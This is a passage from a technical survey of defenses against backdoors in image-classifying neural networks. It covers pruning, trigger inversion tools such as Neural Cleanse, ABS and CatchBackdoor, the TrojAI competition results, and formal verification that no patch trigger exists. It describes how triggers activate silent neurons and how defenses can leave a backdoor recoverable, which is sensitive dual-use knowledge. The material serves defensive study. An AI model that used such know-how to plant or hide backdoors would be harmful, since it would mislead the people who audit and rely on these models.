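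Real networks behaved similarly. For the same size of change, Wu and Wang's backdoored networks made more errors than a normal network, and most of those errors were predictions of the attacker's target class. But normal networks also contain sensitive neurons, so sensitivity, too, suggests a backdoor but doesn't prove one.

To decide which neurons to prune, they give each one a mask between 0 and 1 that scales its weights. They adjust the masks to minimize

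α · (error on clean data) + (1 − α) · (error on clean data under the worst allowed changes),

where α sets the balance between accuracy and safety. They then prune the neurons whose masks end up below 0.2.

With only 500 clean photographs, this method reduced the attack success rate to below 1% for five of six backdoors and to 3.98% for the sixth. Clean accuracy fell by 1.47 percentage points on average. The method typically removed only about 5% of the network's 4,810 neurons. In the same experiment, fine-pruning left an average attack success rate of 21%, and the rate was 65% for a backdoor whose trigger is a faint pattern blended over the whole picture.

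The results of pruning also depend on which layer the auditor prunes. In a small digit classifier, Wu and Wang removed two neurons from the second layer, which reduced the attack success rate to 0.43% and left clean accuracy at 99.04%. When they instead removed 150 neurons from a later layer, the attack still succeeded 4.42% of the time, and clean accuracy was only 92.48%.

Zheng and colleagues look at a neuron's pre-activation, the value before ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A silent neuron outputs zero on all clean images, but its pre-activation still varies. In the ten-pixel example, the pre-activation ranges from −9.8 to −1.8 on clean images and reaches 0.2 when all ten pixels are fully bright.

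In most neurons, pre-activations form one roughly bell-shaped hump, and adding the trigger hardly moves it. Clean and triggered images form two separate humps in backdoor neurons. An auditor who has the tampered training data can search for these neurons by calculating the entropy of each neuron's pre-activations, a measure of how spread out their distribution is. Among distributions with the same variance, the bell curve has the highest entropy, so a neuron with two humps has lower entropy.

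With only clean data, the auditor sees one hump. But many networks use batch normalization, which rescales values inside the network and stores the mean and variance they had during training. If the training data included triggered images, the stored mean and variance reflect both humps and won't match what the auditor measures on clean data.

Suppose a neuron's clean values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a tenth of the training images contained a trigger that shifts the mean to 5. The stored mean is then 0.5 and the stored variance 3.25. Zheng and colleagues measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For two bell curves it is

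log(σ̃/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ̃)²)/(2σ̃²) − ½,

where μ and σ are the clean mean and standard deviation, and μ̃ and σ̃ are the stored ones. The neuron in this example scores 0.28, while a neuron that ignores the trigger scores close to zero.

The test works only if the attacker left these traces. The network must use batch normalization and must have learned the backdoor from triggered examples. Zheng and colleagues exclude attackers who edit the weights directly. A mismatch could also have an innocent cause, such as a difference between the auditor's clean images and the original training images.

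### How the methods fared in later tests

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, argue that substitutes like these often disagree with the trigger-activated change, the measurement they are meant to replace. They tested several methods against six backdoors on each of three image collections. The average attack success rates were:

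| Images | No defense | Fine-pruning | Adversarial neuron pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 99.7% | 19.6% | 49.3% |
| German traffic signs, 43 classes | 99.0% | 65.4% | 59.4% |
| Photographs, 200 classes | 99.8% | 33.4% | 80.9% |

The averages combine cases where a defense removed a backdoor almost completely with cases where it had little or no effect. On the ten-class photographs, fine-pruning cut the attack success rate to 0.8% for a backdoor triggered by slightly warping the picture, but left it at 100% for one triggered by a simple visible patch. Adversarial neuron pruning left the blended-pattern backdoor at 91%, whereas Wu and Wang had reported 0.46% with the same kind of network and the same photographs. The two teams used somewhat different settings and amounts of clean data, and it isn't clear which difference was responsible.

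These numbers probably understate what fine-pruning can do. Iwahana and colleagues were comparing it with their own method, which left about 2.4% on each of the first two collections. They also pruned a fixed 20% of neurons, whereas Liu and colleagues had to remove at least 68% of the layer, so pruning may have stopped before it reached the backdoor.

Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, chose the amount of pruning more favorably. They tried several levels and, among those that brought the attack success rate to 10% or less, picked the one that left the model most accurate. Fine-pruning met the target for all nine combinations of three backdoors and three image collections. This way of choosing a level suited their purpose, which was to study the damage to clean accuracy, but it requires the trigger, so an auditor without the trigger couldn't use it.

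Auditors have to choose how many neurons to prune using only clean data. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tries pruning between 10% and 95% of neurons in models that process both pictures and text, then picks the highest share that lowers ordinary performance by no more than 2.5%. This rule is close to the original stopping rule from 2018.

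Average accuracy is an imperfect guide for such a rule because it can hide a large loss in one class. On photographs in 100 classes, Song and colleagues found that adversarial neuron pruning lowered overall accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points but lowered accuracy on one class by 52 points. A loss that large in one class of 100 lowers overall accuracy by only about half a point. Fine-pruning did less damage but had the same problem, lowering overall accuracy by 0.55 points and accuracy on the worst class by 16 points.

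Ranking by average output may contribute to this. A neuron that responds strongly to one class in 100 is off most of the time, so its average is low and it is removed relatively early. The auditor should therefore check accuracy class by class before accepting a repaired network.

The worst-affected class is not a reliable sign of the attacker's target. The class that lost 52 points was the target, but in 36 of the 48 combinations of images, backdoor and repair method that Song and colleagues report, the target was never the worst-affected class.

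### Backdoors that survive their removal

A low attack success rate doesn't prove that a backdoor is gone. Zhu and colleagues compared a backdoored network, the same network after a defense, and a normally trained one. They identified the backdoor neurons by their trigger-activated change and measured how similarly those neurons responded to triggered inputs in the three networks. On their scale, the backdoored network scores 1 and the normal network scores 0.

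After several widely used defenses, the attack success rate was close to zero but the score remained high. The backdoor neurons still responded to the trigger much as before, and only the final answer had changed. Zhu and colleagues also showed that a slightly altered trigger could restore the hidden behavior.

The ten-pixel example shows how this can happen. Suppose the attacker's trigger sets all ten pixels to 0.99. They sum to 9.9, so *s* is 0.1 and the target class wins by 2. A defense that halves the neuron's influence, from 50 to 25, makes the target class lose by 0.5. The attack success rate drops from 100% to zero, but *s* is still 0.1. If the pixels are slightly brighter, at 1, the target class wins by 2 again despite the defense.

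Pruning the neuron completely would have prevented this, because its output would stay at zero whatever the input. Any behavior that remains after pruning must come from the neurons the auditor kept, which is a reason to worry about methods that stop early or search only one layer.

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) likewise found that a defense can achieve a very low attack success rate without eliminating the backdoor's features. This matters because people often fine-tune a repaired network for a new task, and an attacker may be able to use the remaining features to restore the backdoor.

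An auditor can't calculate Zhu and colleagues' score, because it requires both the trigger and a normally trained version of the network. To find out what a silent neuron does, the auditor first needs an input that turns it on.

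## Searching for inputs that wake silent neurons

Only about three random images in a hundred trillion activate the silent neuron in the ten-pixel example, so someone testing a million images per second would need more than a year, on average, to find one. Working backward from the neuron to solve for an input that activates it is much quicker, as MineSweeper does with a date check.

### Solving for one neuron

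If every pixel lies between 0 and 1, the highest possible pre-activation of a first-layer neuron is its bias plus the sum of its positive weights. If that total is zero or less, no image can turn the neuron on. In the ten-pixel example, the total is 10 − 9.8 = 0.2, reached when all ten pixels are 1.

Inputs that wake neurons in later layers are harder to find, because the pre-activations of these neurons change slope whenever an earlier neuron switches on or off. The auditor can choose a starting image and fix every earlier neuron in the state it has for that image. Both the pre-activation and the conditions for staying in that activation region are then linear in the pixels. Linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints, finds the highest value the pre-activation can reach in the region. If this value is positive, the auditor has an input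 that wakes the neuron. If it is zero or less, no input in the region wakes the neuron, so the auditor flips the state of one earlier neuron and solves again.

The two-input network from the start of the discussion needs one such flip. Its relevant neurons are *a* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *b* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) and *d* = ReLU(−0.5*a* + 0.1*b*). Suppose both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the auditor wants to wake *d*, starting from the input (1, −1):

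1. On this input *a* is on and *b* is off, so the pre-activation of *d* is −0.5(*x*₁ − *x*₂). Since *a* is on only if *x*₁ − *x*₂ is positive, *d* stays off throughout the region.
2. The auditor flips *b* to on. The pre-activation of *d* becomes −0.5(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + 0.1(*x*₁ + *x*₂), or −0.4*x*₁ + 0.6*x*₂, and it rises toward 0.2 as the inputs approach (1, 1).

At (1, 0.9), for example, the pre-activation is 0.14, which turns *d* on and changes the winning class from class 1 at the starting point to class 2. With only two earlier neurons, the auditor could have checked every combination of their states, but in a deep network an auditor usually has time to check only a small fraction.

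### Waking the neuron is not enough

An input that activates a backdoor neuron may still get the correct label. In the ten-pixel example, suppose the auditor starts from a clean image with all ten pixels at 0.8 and searches for the closest image that activates the neuron, measuring distance by the largest change to any pixel. The solver raises each pixel to just over 0.98. The sum is barely above 9.8, *s* is barely above zero, and the target class's score is still almost 3 below the correct class's.

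The label flips only when *s* exceeds 0.06, so the pixels must sum to more than 9.86. While the neuron is on, the target's lead *m* is also a linear function of the pixels, so the auditor can add *m* > 0 as another constraint. The closest solution now has each pixel just above 0.986. The solver finds it as easily as before, although a random image would satisfy the stricter condition only about 1/35 as often.

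In a deeper network, the label also depends on neurons after the one being tested. To keep the problem linear, the auditor has to fix their states too, which adds to the combinations to search.

### What the exact tools looked for

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced DeepConcolic, a tool that uses this method to turn on as many neurons as possible. It starts with a collection of one ordinary image. In each round it picks a neuron that no image in the collection has turned on, and the image that comes closest to turning it on. It keeps the earlier neurons in the same states as for that image and solves for the nearest image that turns on the chosen neuron. If the result is close enough to an image whose label is known, the tool adds it to the collection, and later rounds can start from it.

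DeepConcolic used linear programming to turn on 97.60% of the neurons in a digit classifier and 84.98% in a classifier of small photographs. DeepXplore, an earlier tool that follows gradients, finished in seconds instead of hours but turned on only 78% to 83%. The neurons that DeepConcolic didn't turn on may be impossible to turn on, or the tool may have run out of time before finding inputs that would do so.

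Under this measure, an input succeeds if it turns a neuron on, however weakly. Sun and colleagues covered far fewer cases when they tried to push neurons past set upper and lower limits. The strength of activation matters for backdoors because a neuron that is barely on may not affect the label.

DeepConcolic searches for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that the network should give them the same label but doesn't. In one set of tests, Sun and colleagues counted only examples in which no pixel's brightness changed by more than 0.3. This limit would exclude Gu and colleagues' first trigger, which makes a dark pixel bright. In another set, they allowed changes of any size in up to 100 pixels, which would include the trigger.

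DeepCheck, the tool that rewrites a network as a program, looks only for changes to one or two pixels that flip the label while every neuron stays in the same state, so it never activates a silent neuron. Gopinath and colleagues (2018) found at least one such single-pixel change for each of the ten digit images they tried. Three images had only one pixel that worked, and an image of a 7 had 47. Because their network was an ordinary one, these results show that flipping the label of one image is weak evidence of a backdoor, since a backdoor's trigger should work on many images.

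Neither team tested its tool on a backdoored network. Their results show that exact search is feasible on small classifiers, but not how often it would find a planted trigger. The teams that did test backdoored networks used approximate methods, which scale better but can miss a trigger.

### A baseline that ignores paths

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues reconstruct a possible trigger by adjusting a change to the input until the output switches. This method, called trigger inversion, doesn't involve choosing a neuron or path. They reason that a backdoor gives the network a shortcut to the target label, so the smallest change that sends every image to that label should be unusually small.

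For each label in turn, Neural Cleanse gives every pixel a new color *t* and a strength *q* between 0 and 1, so that

new value = (1 − *q*) · old value + *q* · *t*.

It then uses gradient descent to find the *q* and *t* that minimize

(error in producing the chosen label) + λ · (sum of all *q*).

The second term penalizes large patches, and the tool adjusts λ during the search so that more than 99% of clean images still switch to the chosen label.

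The result is one candidate trigger per label. The tool flags a label as suspicious if its trigger's size is below the median by more than twice the typical distance from the median.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, all six backdoored networks scored above 3, and the matching clean networks all scored below 2. But in a network that recognizes 1,283 faces, the tool also flagged 23 labels that had no backdoor. Checking all the labels in that network took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours with a version that stops early on unpromising labels.

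The reconstructed triggers activated the same neurons as the real ones. In the digit classifier, Wang and colleagues looked at the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that the trigger affected most. These backdoor neurons had an average output of 1.19 on clean images, 4.20 with the reconstructed trigger and 4.74 with the real one. Because their average on clean images was above zero, an auditor looking only for neurons that output zero on clean images would have missed at least some of them.

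This kind of search can fail when a neuron is completely silent. In the ten-pixel example, a small change to a clean image leaves *s* at zero and *m* at −3, so the derivative of the error with respect to every pixel is zero and gradient descent has no direction to follow. Fine-tuning fails to change silent neurons for the same reason. Neural Cleanse presumably works on real networks because their backdoors respond a little to part of the trigger, which gives the search a nonzero gradient.

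### Setting a neuron's output by hand

The auditor can avoid the missing gradient by changing the neuron instead of the image. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019), short for Artificial Brain Stimulation, replaces one neuron's output with a range of values and tracks the scores of all the labels. If raising the output makes one label's score jump whatever the starting image, the method marks the neuron as suspect.

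In the ten-pixel example, an auditor who raises *s* from zero sees the target class become the top prediction at 0.06. This test uses one neuron and one clean image, and the auditor doesn't need to know what would turn the neuron on. The auditor then looks for an image that raises the neuron's pre-activation, which changes with the pixels even while the neuron is off.

This second step is necessary because the auditor can set a neuron to values that no image produces. If the factor multiplying *s* were 10 instead of 50, the label would flip only when *s* exceeded 0.3. No image can raise *s* above 0.2, so the suspect neuron would be harmless. A neuron can also raise one label's score because it detects a real feature of that class. ABS therefore tries to build a trigger for each suspect neuron, and reports a backdoor only if the trigger consistently sends images from other classes to the same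 label.

Liu and colleagues (2019) tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks. With one clean image per label, it detected over 90% of the backdoors in most settings. They also compared it with Neural Cleanse on a photo classifier. Neural Cleanse found every backdoor whose trigger covered at most 4% of the picture, and none whose trigger covered more than 6%. For triggers covering 6%, its detection rate fell from about 67% with 50,000 images to 20% with ten images.

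ABS assumes that raising a single neuron's activation is enough to set off the backdoor. This held for the networks in the study, but Liu and colleagues point out that other attacks could require several neurons together. Extending the method to groups of neurons would be simple to program but would take a lot of computation, because a layer of 512 neurons contains 130,816 pairs and more than 22 million groups of three.

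*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) disturbs all the neurons at once, so it doesn't need to choose a group. It reuses Wu and Wang's search for the small weight changes that cause the most errors on clean images, then checks whether those errors are concentrated on one label. It also separates the features that support correct answers from those that lead to wrong ones, which makes backdoored networks easier to tell from clean ones.

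Xu and colleagues report that BAN detected backdoors about 10% more successfully, on average, than BTI-DBF, the best earlier method they tested. BTI-DBF looks for backdoor features that stand out from ordinary ones, and it could miss the simple patches of Gu and colleagues because their features didn't stand out enough. A tool that catches newer attacks may therefore still miss older ones.

### Following the influential neurons

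Jin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CatchBackdoor*, search for a whole path instead of a single neuron. They define a neuron's contribution as

∂*L*/∂φ,

where φ is the neuron's average output across the picture and *L* is the error on the image's correct label. The contribution is large if a small change in the neuron's output would have a large effect on the error. An image's path consists of the neurons with the largest contributions in each layer, normally three per layer, and the connections between them.

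The search has four steps:

1. Run a clean image, or even random noise, through the network and record its path.
2. Change the input repeatedly to increase the contributions of the neurons on the path. Jin and colleagues call this fuzzing, after the software testing method. The neurons that appear most often on the resulting paths form the candidate backdoor path.
3. Calculate how this path responds to each pixel and use the result, *t*, as a trigger. Each test image is the original plus 0.5*t*, with pixel values kept between 0 and 255.
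4. Classify the test images. If more than 50% receive the same label, flag the network as backdoored and that label as the probable target.

The method relies on the assumption that different starting images lead to the same backdoor path, which Jin and colleagues support with experiments. In a backdoored digit classifier, they measured the overlap between the path found by fuzzing and the path the backdoor uses, dividing the number of neurons on both paths by the number on at least one. The overlap rose to about 0.6 after 35 rounds and then stayed there. If the two paths have the same number of neurons, about three quarters of each path's neurons are shared. The result was similar whether the search started from a clean digit, random noise or an image from another dataset.

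They also saw the backdoor path become partly active when an image contained only part of the trigger. This helps explain how a gradual search can find a trigger. With a sharp threshold like the one in the ten-pixel example, most partial triggers would have no effect.

Jin and colleagues found that the 50% threshold easily separated 50 backdoored networks from 50 clean ones. Thresholds between 40% and 60% usually worked well too. A clean digit classifier spread its labels for the altered images fairly evenly over the ten digits, whereas the backdoored ones gave most of the images the target label. The thresholds were examined on the same 100 networks, so the separation might be less clean on others.

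CatchBackdoor detects large triggers better than methods that look for a small patch. The table gives the share of altered images that a backdoored photo classifier switched to the target label. "Missed" means the share was too low to detect the backdoor. K-Arm is another trigger inversion tool.

| Trigger size in pixels | Share of the picture | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | CatchBackdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
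| 3 × 3 | 0.9% | 81.6% | 92.0% | 93.6% |
| 7 × 7 | 4.8% | 74.2% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.8% | Missed | 78.4% | 80.4% |
| 13 × 13 | 16.5% | Missed | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| 18 × 18 | 31.6% | Missed | Missed | 72.8% |
| 22 × 22 | 47.3% | Missed | Missed | 70.2% |

The share exceeded the threshold by less for a digit classifier, falling to 56.2% for the largest trigger. It was also close to the threshold for a backdoor that changes the style of the whole picture, ranging from 54.8% to 61.4% depending on the network.

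CatchBackdoor was weaker than K-Arm on some clean-label attacks, in which the attacker can alter training examples but can't choose their labels (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*). On one digit classifier, K-Arm switched 86.8% of images to the attacker's target label, while CatchBackdoor switched 82.0%. The weakness is modest, since both methods detected the backdoor. Jin and colleagues suspect that the path CatchBackdoor finds is less closely tied to the target label in these attacks and may misdirect the search.

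CatchBackdoor follows influence and never measures how rare a path is, though it resembles a search for rarely taken paths. A neuron that is on for every clean image can have a large contribution and so end up on the backdoor path.

A silent neuron can also have a large contribution. In the ten-pixel example, the derivative of the error with respect to *s* is 50 · *L*′(*m*), which isn't zero even when the neuron is off, so CatchBackdoor's definition would rank the neuron as influential. But the derivative with respect to the pixels is still zero on clean images, so the steps that change the input would have no gradient to follow.

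### Paths as a record of strange inputs

Some newer methods use paths to examine inputs the auditor already has instead of searching for new ones. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*, define a path as one neuron from each layer. They start with a random path, swap one neuron at a time, and keep a swap if it better separates normal inputs from strange ones. To judge an input, they check whether the outputs of the neurons on the path fall inside a boundary drawn around those for the training data. They set the cutoff so that 95% of normal inputs pass.

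Zhao and colleagues designed the method for adversarial examples, random noise and pictures unlike the training data, not for backdoor triggers. A triggered image might produce unusual outputs along such a path, but the auditor would have to come across one first. Choosing the path also requires examples of the strange inputs the auditor wants to find.

The active-path method for intrusion detection targets backdoors. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the sum entering the output is linear, so each input feature contributes its coefficient multiplied by its value. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* describes how to group inputs with similar contributions and compare each group with the largest one, which should represent normal behavior. A feature that contributes far more in a small group than in the largest may be a trigger.

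In the ten-pixel example, each pixel contributes nothing to *m* on clean images, because the neuron is off and all ten coefficients are zero. With all ten pixels at 1, each coefficient is 50 and each pixel contributes 50, so triggered images would form an obvious separate group.

The method works only if some of the data already contain the trigger. In the intrusion detection experiments, it was enough for 1% of the samples to contain it. An auditor could therefore use the method on the tampered training data, but not on clean data alone. Someone who knows the field still has to inspect the unusual group, because an important legitimate feature can look much like a trigger.

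### Natural triggers and false alarms

The label "airplane" doesn't look harmful in itself, as a worm's attack on a website would, so a search needs another way to recognize success. Neural Cleanse uses the size of the trigger, and CatchBackdoor uses the share of images that end up with the same label.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, also use the share of images but set the threshold at 80%. They can't rely on small size, because they look for triggers that restyle or warp the picture and may change nearly every pixel. Instead, they train a second network to transform the images, and require the transformed images to stay close to the originals and to produce similar values in a chosen group of neurons. Their tool classified 93% of networks correctly, on average.

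Requiring one change to work on many images rules out most ordinary adversarial examples, but not every change that works on many images is a backdoor. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a bird-recognition network with no planted backdoor. A 25-by-25-pixel patch showing the eye and beak of a junco, a small songbird, made the network label 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos. The network had learned what a junco looks like, and the patch showed enough of one to produce that label.

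A search can also settle on a natural feature even when a real trigger exists. Liu and colleagues (2019) ran Neural Cleanse on a network with a yellow rectangle as the trigger for "airplane". It found a pattern close to the rectangle in about 60% of runs and something that looked like a wing in the other 40%.

False alarms of this kind are common. In the second round of TrojAI, a backdoor detection competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, many classes were signs that differed only in a small symbol. A patch resembling one sign's symbol could make the network mistake another sign for it. ABS flagged 218 of the 552 clean networks. The planted triggers ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels, so a stricter size limit would have missed the large ones. With a limit of 3,200 pixels, ABS flagged more than 400 of the clean networks.

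EX-RAY checks whether a trigger found by another tool uses the same features that normally separate the two classes. For example, if the trigger makes a model label hummingbirds as juncos, EX-RAY looks in a late layer for the smallest set of neurons whose values, when swapped between pictures of the two birds, swap the labels. It then finds a second set in the same way by comparing pictures of hummingbirds with and without the trigger. If the two sets overlap heavily, the trigger probably consists of junco features and is natural, but if they have little in common, someone probably planted it.

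The swap has to work in both directions because a trigger can change the label by hiding the features that identify a hummingbird, without adding any that look like a junco's. Copying values in only one direction would miss the hidden features.

On the networks from that round with patch-shaped triggers, the results were:

| | Backdoored networks flagged, of 276 | Clean networks flagged, of 552 |
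|---|---|---|
| ABS alone | 254 | 218 |
| ABS with EX-RAY | 198 | 19 |

EX-RAY removed more than 90% of the false alarms, but it also dismissed 56 real backdoors. Missing some backdoors is hard to avoid, because an attacker can choose a trigger that resembles the target class.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common backdoors are. In the competition, a third of these networks had one. If only one in a hundred did and the error rates stayed the same, about 2% of the alarms from ABS alone would be real, compared with about 17% from ABS combined with EX-RAY. An auditor could reasonably use the combination to decide which networks to study first, but not to accuse a supplier.

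The number of clean images also matters. In the fourth round, auditors had only two to five images instead of 10 to 20, and ABS flagged 355 of 504 clean networks when looking for patches. With so few images, it is easy to find a patch that happens to work on all of them. The original ABS study reported good results with one image per label, but that evidently isn't enough for harder collections. EX-RAY reduced the 355 false alarms to 53, but it also reduced the number of real backdoors found from 137 to 105, out of 143.

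A natural trigger can still be a security problem, since anyone who discovers the junco patch can use it. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about the extra labels that Neural Cleanse flagged, which were easier to reach than the others. Liu and colleagues (2021) suggest discarding or repairing a network with a planted backdoor, whereas one with natural triggers may only need better training data or more careful use.

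An approximate search that finds nothing doesn't prove that no trigger exists, because the trigger may be of a kind the tool can't represent, or the search may have stalled on a neuron that gives it no gradient. If a linear program finds no input that wakes a neuron, it rules out such inputs only within one activation region. A proof that no trigger exists would have to cover all of the relevant regions.

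## Proving that no trigger of a given kind exists

A proof that no trigger of a given kind exists has to rule out every possible patch of that kind, so it works with ranges of pixel values instead of single values.

In the ten-pixel example, suppose a trigger may overwrite any three pixels, and take a clean image with every pixel at 0.5. The seven untouched pixels sum to 3.5, and the other three add between 0 and 3. The neuron's pre-activation therefore lies between −6.3 and −3.3 whatever the trigger, so the neuron stays off and the network predicts the correct class. Since no three-pixel trigger works on this image, none can work on every image.

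The network still has a backdoor, since setting all ten pixels to 1 triggers it. The proof is correct but covers only three-pixel triggers, so an auditor needs to know exactly which property a proof establishes.

### One patch for every image

Fix the trigger's shape and size, a target label *t*, and a set *X* of clean images. Write *x*[*p*, *τ*] for the image *x* after someone stamps a patch with pixel values *τ* at position *p*. A trigger exists for *X* if

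there are a *p* and a *τ* such that every *x* in *X* gives label(*x*[*p*, *τ*]) = *t*.

Absence is the opposite: for every *p* and *τ*, at least one image in *X* keeps some other label.

Most verifiers prove only that no small change alters the label of one particular image. Such a proof can be enough, as it was for the gray image above, but many images can be fooled by some patch. Suppose the patch is one pixel, and image A is classified as the target only if that pixel is above 0.7, while image B is only if it is below 0.3. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, point out that a verifier cannot prove that no single value works on both images if it treats them separately, because each can be fooled on its own.

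*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) studies a stricter version, in which the patch must work on every image in a region of inputs. Wurm proved that deciding whether such a trigger exists is harder, in the worst case, than certifying robustness. Unless a widely held assumption of complexity theory is false, no method can answer the question with a modest number of ordinary robustness checks. If the patch only has to work on a finite set of images, a solver can write out the condition for each image and search only for the patch.

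### Bounding the scores for all patches at once

*Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) uses abstract interpretation to prove that no trigger of a given kind exists. Abstract interpretation runs a program on sets of values and keeps a description guaranteed to contain every real result. The paper's version gives each neuron a lowest and highest value, plus two linear bounds that depend on the previous layer.

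Suppose a ReLU neuron's pre-activation *z* lies between *l* and *u*. If *u* is zero or less, the output is exactly zero, and if *l* is zero or more, it is exactly *z*. Otherwise the neuron could be on or off, and the method only requires the output to be at least zero and at most

*u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this over-approximation may include activations that no real input produces, but must never exclude one that a real input can produce.

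Activations that the bounds allow but the network never produces can look like triggers. If the patch in the ten-pixel example covers all ten pixels, *z* runs from −9.8 to 0.2. With every pixel at 0.5, *z* is −4.8 and the neuron is off, but the bound allows an output of up to 0.1. An output of 0.1 would make the target class win by 2, so a solver working from the bounds could report a harmless gray patch as a trigger.

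For one target label, Pham and Sun's algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a position for the patch. A 3 × 3 patch fits into a 28 × 28 picture of a digit in 676 positions.
2. For each image, let the pixels under the patch take any value from 0 to 1, keep the rest unchanged, and bound the score of every label.
3. If the target's highest possible score is no higher than another label's lowest, no patch at this position works on this image. Clear the position and go to the next one.
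4. Otherwise, add the image's constraints to a list. The patch pixels are the same unknowns for every image, so a solution has to work on all of them.
5. After the last image, ask a solver for pixel values that satisfy the whole list. If none exist, clear the position.
6. If the solver finds values, test them on the real network. If they fail, or if the solver gives up, search for a working patch by optimization.

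As soon as the algorithm finds a patch that works on every image, it returns UNSAFE and the patch. It returns SAFE if it clears all positions, and UNKNOWN if it can neither clear some position nor find a patch there. Loose bounds can turn a SAFE into an UNKNOWN, but they can't produce a false SAFE. An UNSAFE result is easy to check by stamping the patch on the images.

### From a set of images to a success rate

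Real backdoors fail on some images, and a single failure is enough for the algorithm to return SAFE. Pham and Sun therefore run it repeatedly on random sets of *K* images. If a trigger works on a share *θ* of all images, it works on all *K* with probability *θᴷ*, so the algorithm returns SAFE for at most 1 − *θᴷ* of the sets on average. With *θ* = 0.9 and *K* = 5, that is about 41%. If it returns SAFE for clearly more than 41% of the sets, the auditor has statistical evidence that no patch of this shape has a success rate of 90% or more.

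A sequential test determines when the evidence is strong enough, and an UNKNOWN result counts against safety. In Pham and Sun's example, the network has three hidden layers of ten neurons and the test has error rates of 1%. For target label 0, the test stopped after 95 sets, the fewest that could have satisfied it, so every set must have been SAFE. Label 2 took 188 sets.

The choice of *K* is a compromise. For almost any single image, some patch fools the model, so *K* = 1 would rarely give a SAFE result. With *K* = 100, nearly every set would be SAFE even if there were a trigger that works on 90% of images, because it would almost never work on all 100.

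### How large the verified networks were

In their largest experiment, Pham and Sun used one set of 100 images and looked for 3 × 3 triggers in 51 digit classifiers trained on clean data. Forty-five were small, with three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons. The other six were three convolutional networks and three larger fully connected ones, including one with three layers of 1,024 neurons. Each classifier had ten target labels, which made 510 tasks. The algorithm returned SAFE on 455 of them (89%), including every task for the six larger networks. It took between 14 seconds and almost six hours per label on a small network, and between six minutes and four hours on a larger one.

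The 89% offers limited reassurance, because a SAFE result on one set of 100 images rules out only triggers that work almost every time. Pham and Sun tested the stronger claim, about success rates, on only six of the small networks. With *K* = 5 and *θ* = 0.9, they verified all ten labels for three of these networks and nine labels for a fourth. The largest of the three had five layers of 50 ReLU neurons, and verifying it took nearly six hours. A network of the same size with a smoother activation function, tanh, reached the ten-hour limit on every label.

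Pham and Sun found triggers in one of the networks that nobody had backdoored, a small tanh network. These 3 × 3 patches sent at least 80% of images to the label 2 or 5. An UNSAFE result therefore proves that a working trigger exists, but the trigger may be accidental, like the junco patch in the bird classifier.

Pham and Sun also trained 45 networks on tampered data. The backdoor worked in 33 of them, and in every one the method recovered the exact white square they had planted, in 50 seconds on average. An auditor would have a harder time, because they ran this test only on images for which they knew the planted trigger fooled the network.

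### Handing the question to existing verifiers

*VPN* (Sun, Usman and colleagues, 2022) uses existing verification programs to search for triggers. The method takes one image, treats the pixels under a patch as unknowns, and runs the verifier to find values that make the network classify the image as the target. It then tries the resulting patch on the other images. If the patch fails on too many of them, the method excludes those exact values and runs the verifier again.

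To prove that no trigger exists, the method counts images on which no patch works. A trigger that fails on at most *k* images must work on at least one of any *k* + 1, so finding *k* + 1 such images rules it out. But the method checks each image separately, so the proof can't succeed if every image has some patch that works on it, even a different one each time, as with A and B. Excluding one set of patch values at a time is also slow, because the verifier can return an almost identical patch. The published algorithm also treats a timeout as proof that no patch works, so an auditor would have to record timeouts separately before relying on a "poisoning free" result.

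The experiments tested only how well the method finds triggers. Sun and colleagues set it to stop at the verifier's first answer, and they used backdoored networks small enough for the verifiers. They then tried the patches on larger networks trained on the same tampered data:

| Images | Network searched | Success rate there | Larger networks | Success rate there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 layers of 10 or 20 neurons | 94.7% to 96.7% | Convolutional, up to 746,138 parameters | 39.9% to 81.1% |
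| Traffic signs | Convolutional, 139,515 parameters | Over 30% | Convolutional, 494,251 parameters | 60% |

The verifier took 85 minutes to complete the traffic-sign search. A trigger found this way is useful because the auditor can test it directly on the large network. A proof that the small network has no such trigger doesn't necessarily hold for the large one, which may have learned a trigger that the small one didn't. Sun and colleagues (2022) suggest that one could calculate when the proof holds for both, but they didn't try this.

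They too found a trigger in clean networks, a patch that made two small digit classifiers answer 2 on 57.3% and 68.2% of images. Triggers from the clean networks did not work on clean convolutional networks, but those from the backdoored networks did. Testing a trigger on a second network might therefore help distinguish planted triggers from accidental ones, but this evidence comes from only a few networks.

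### Which silent neurons a verifier can drop

When a neuron's highest possible pre-activation is zero or less, the standard rule in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) sets its output to exactly zero, so the verifier can drop the neuron for that image and patch position. In the ten-pixel example, the verifier can drop the neuron when a three-pixel patch is placed on the gray image.

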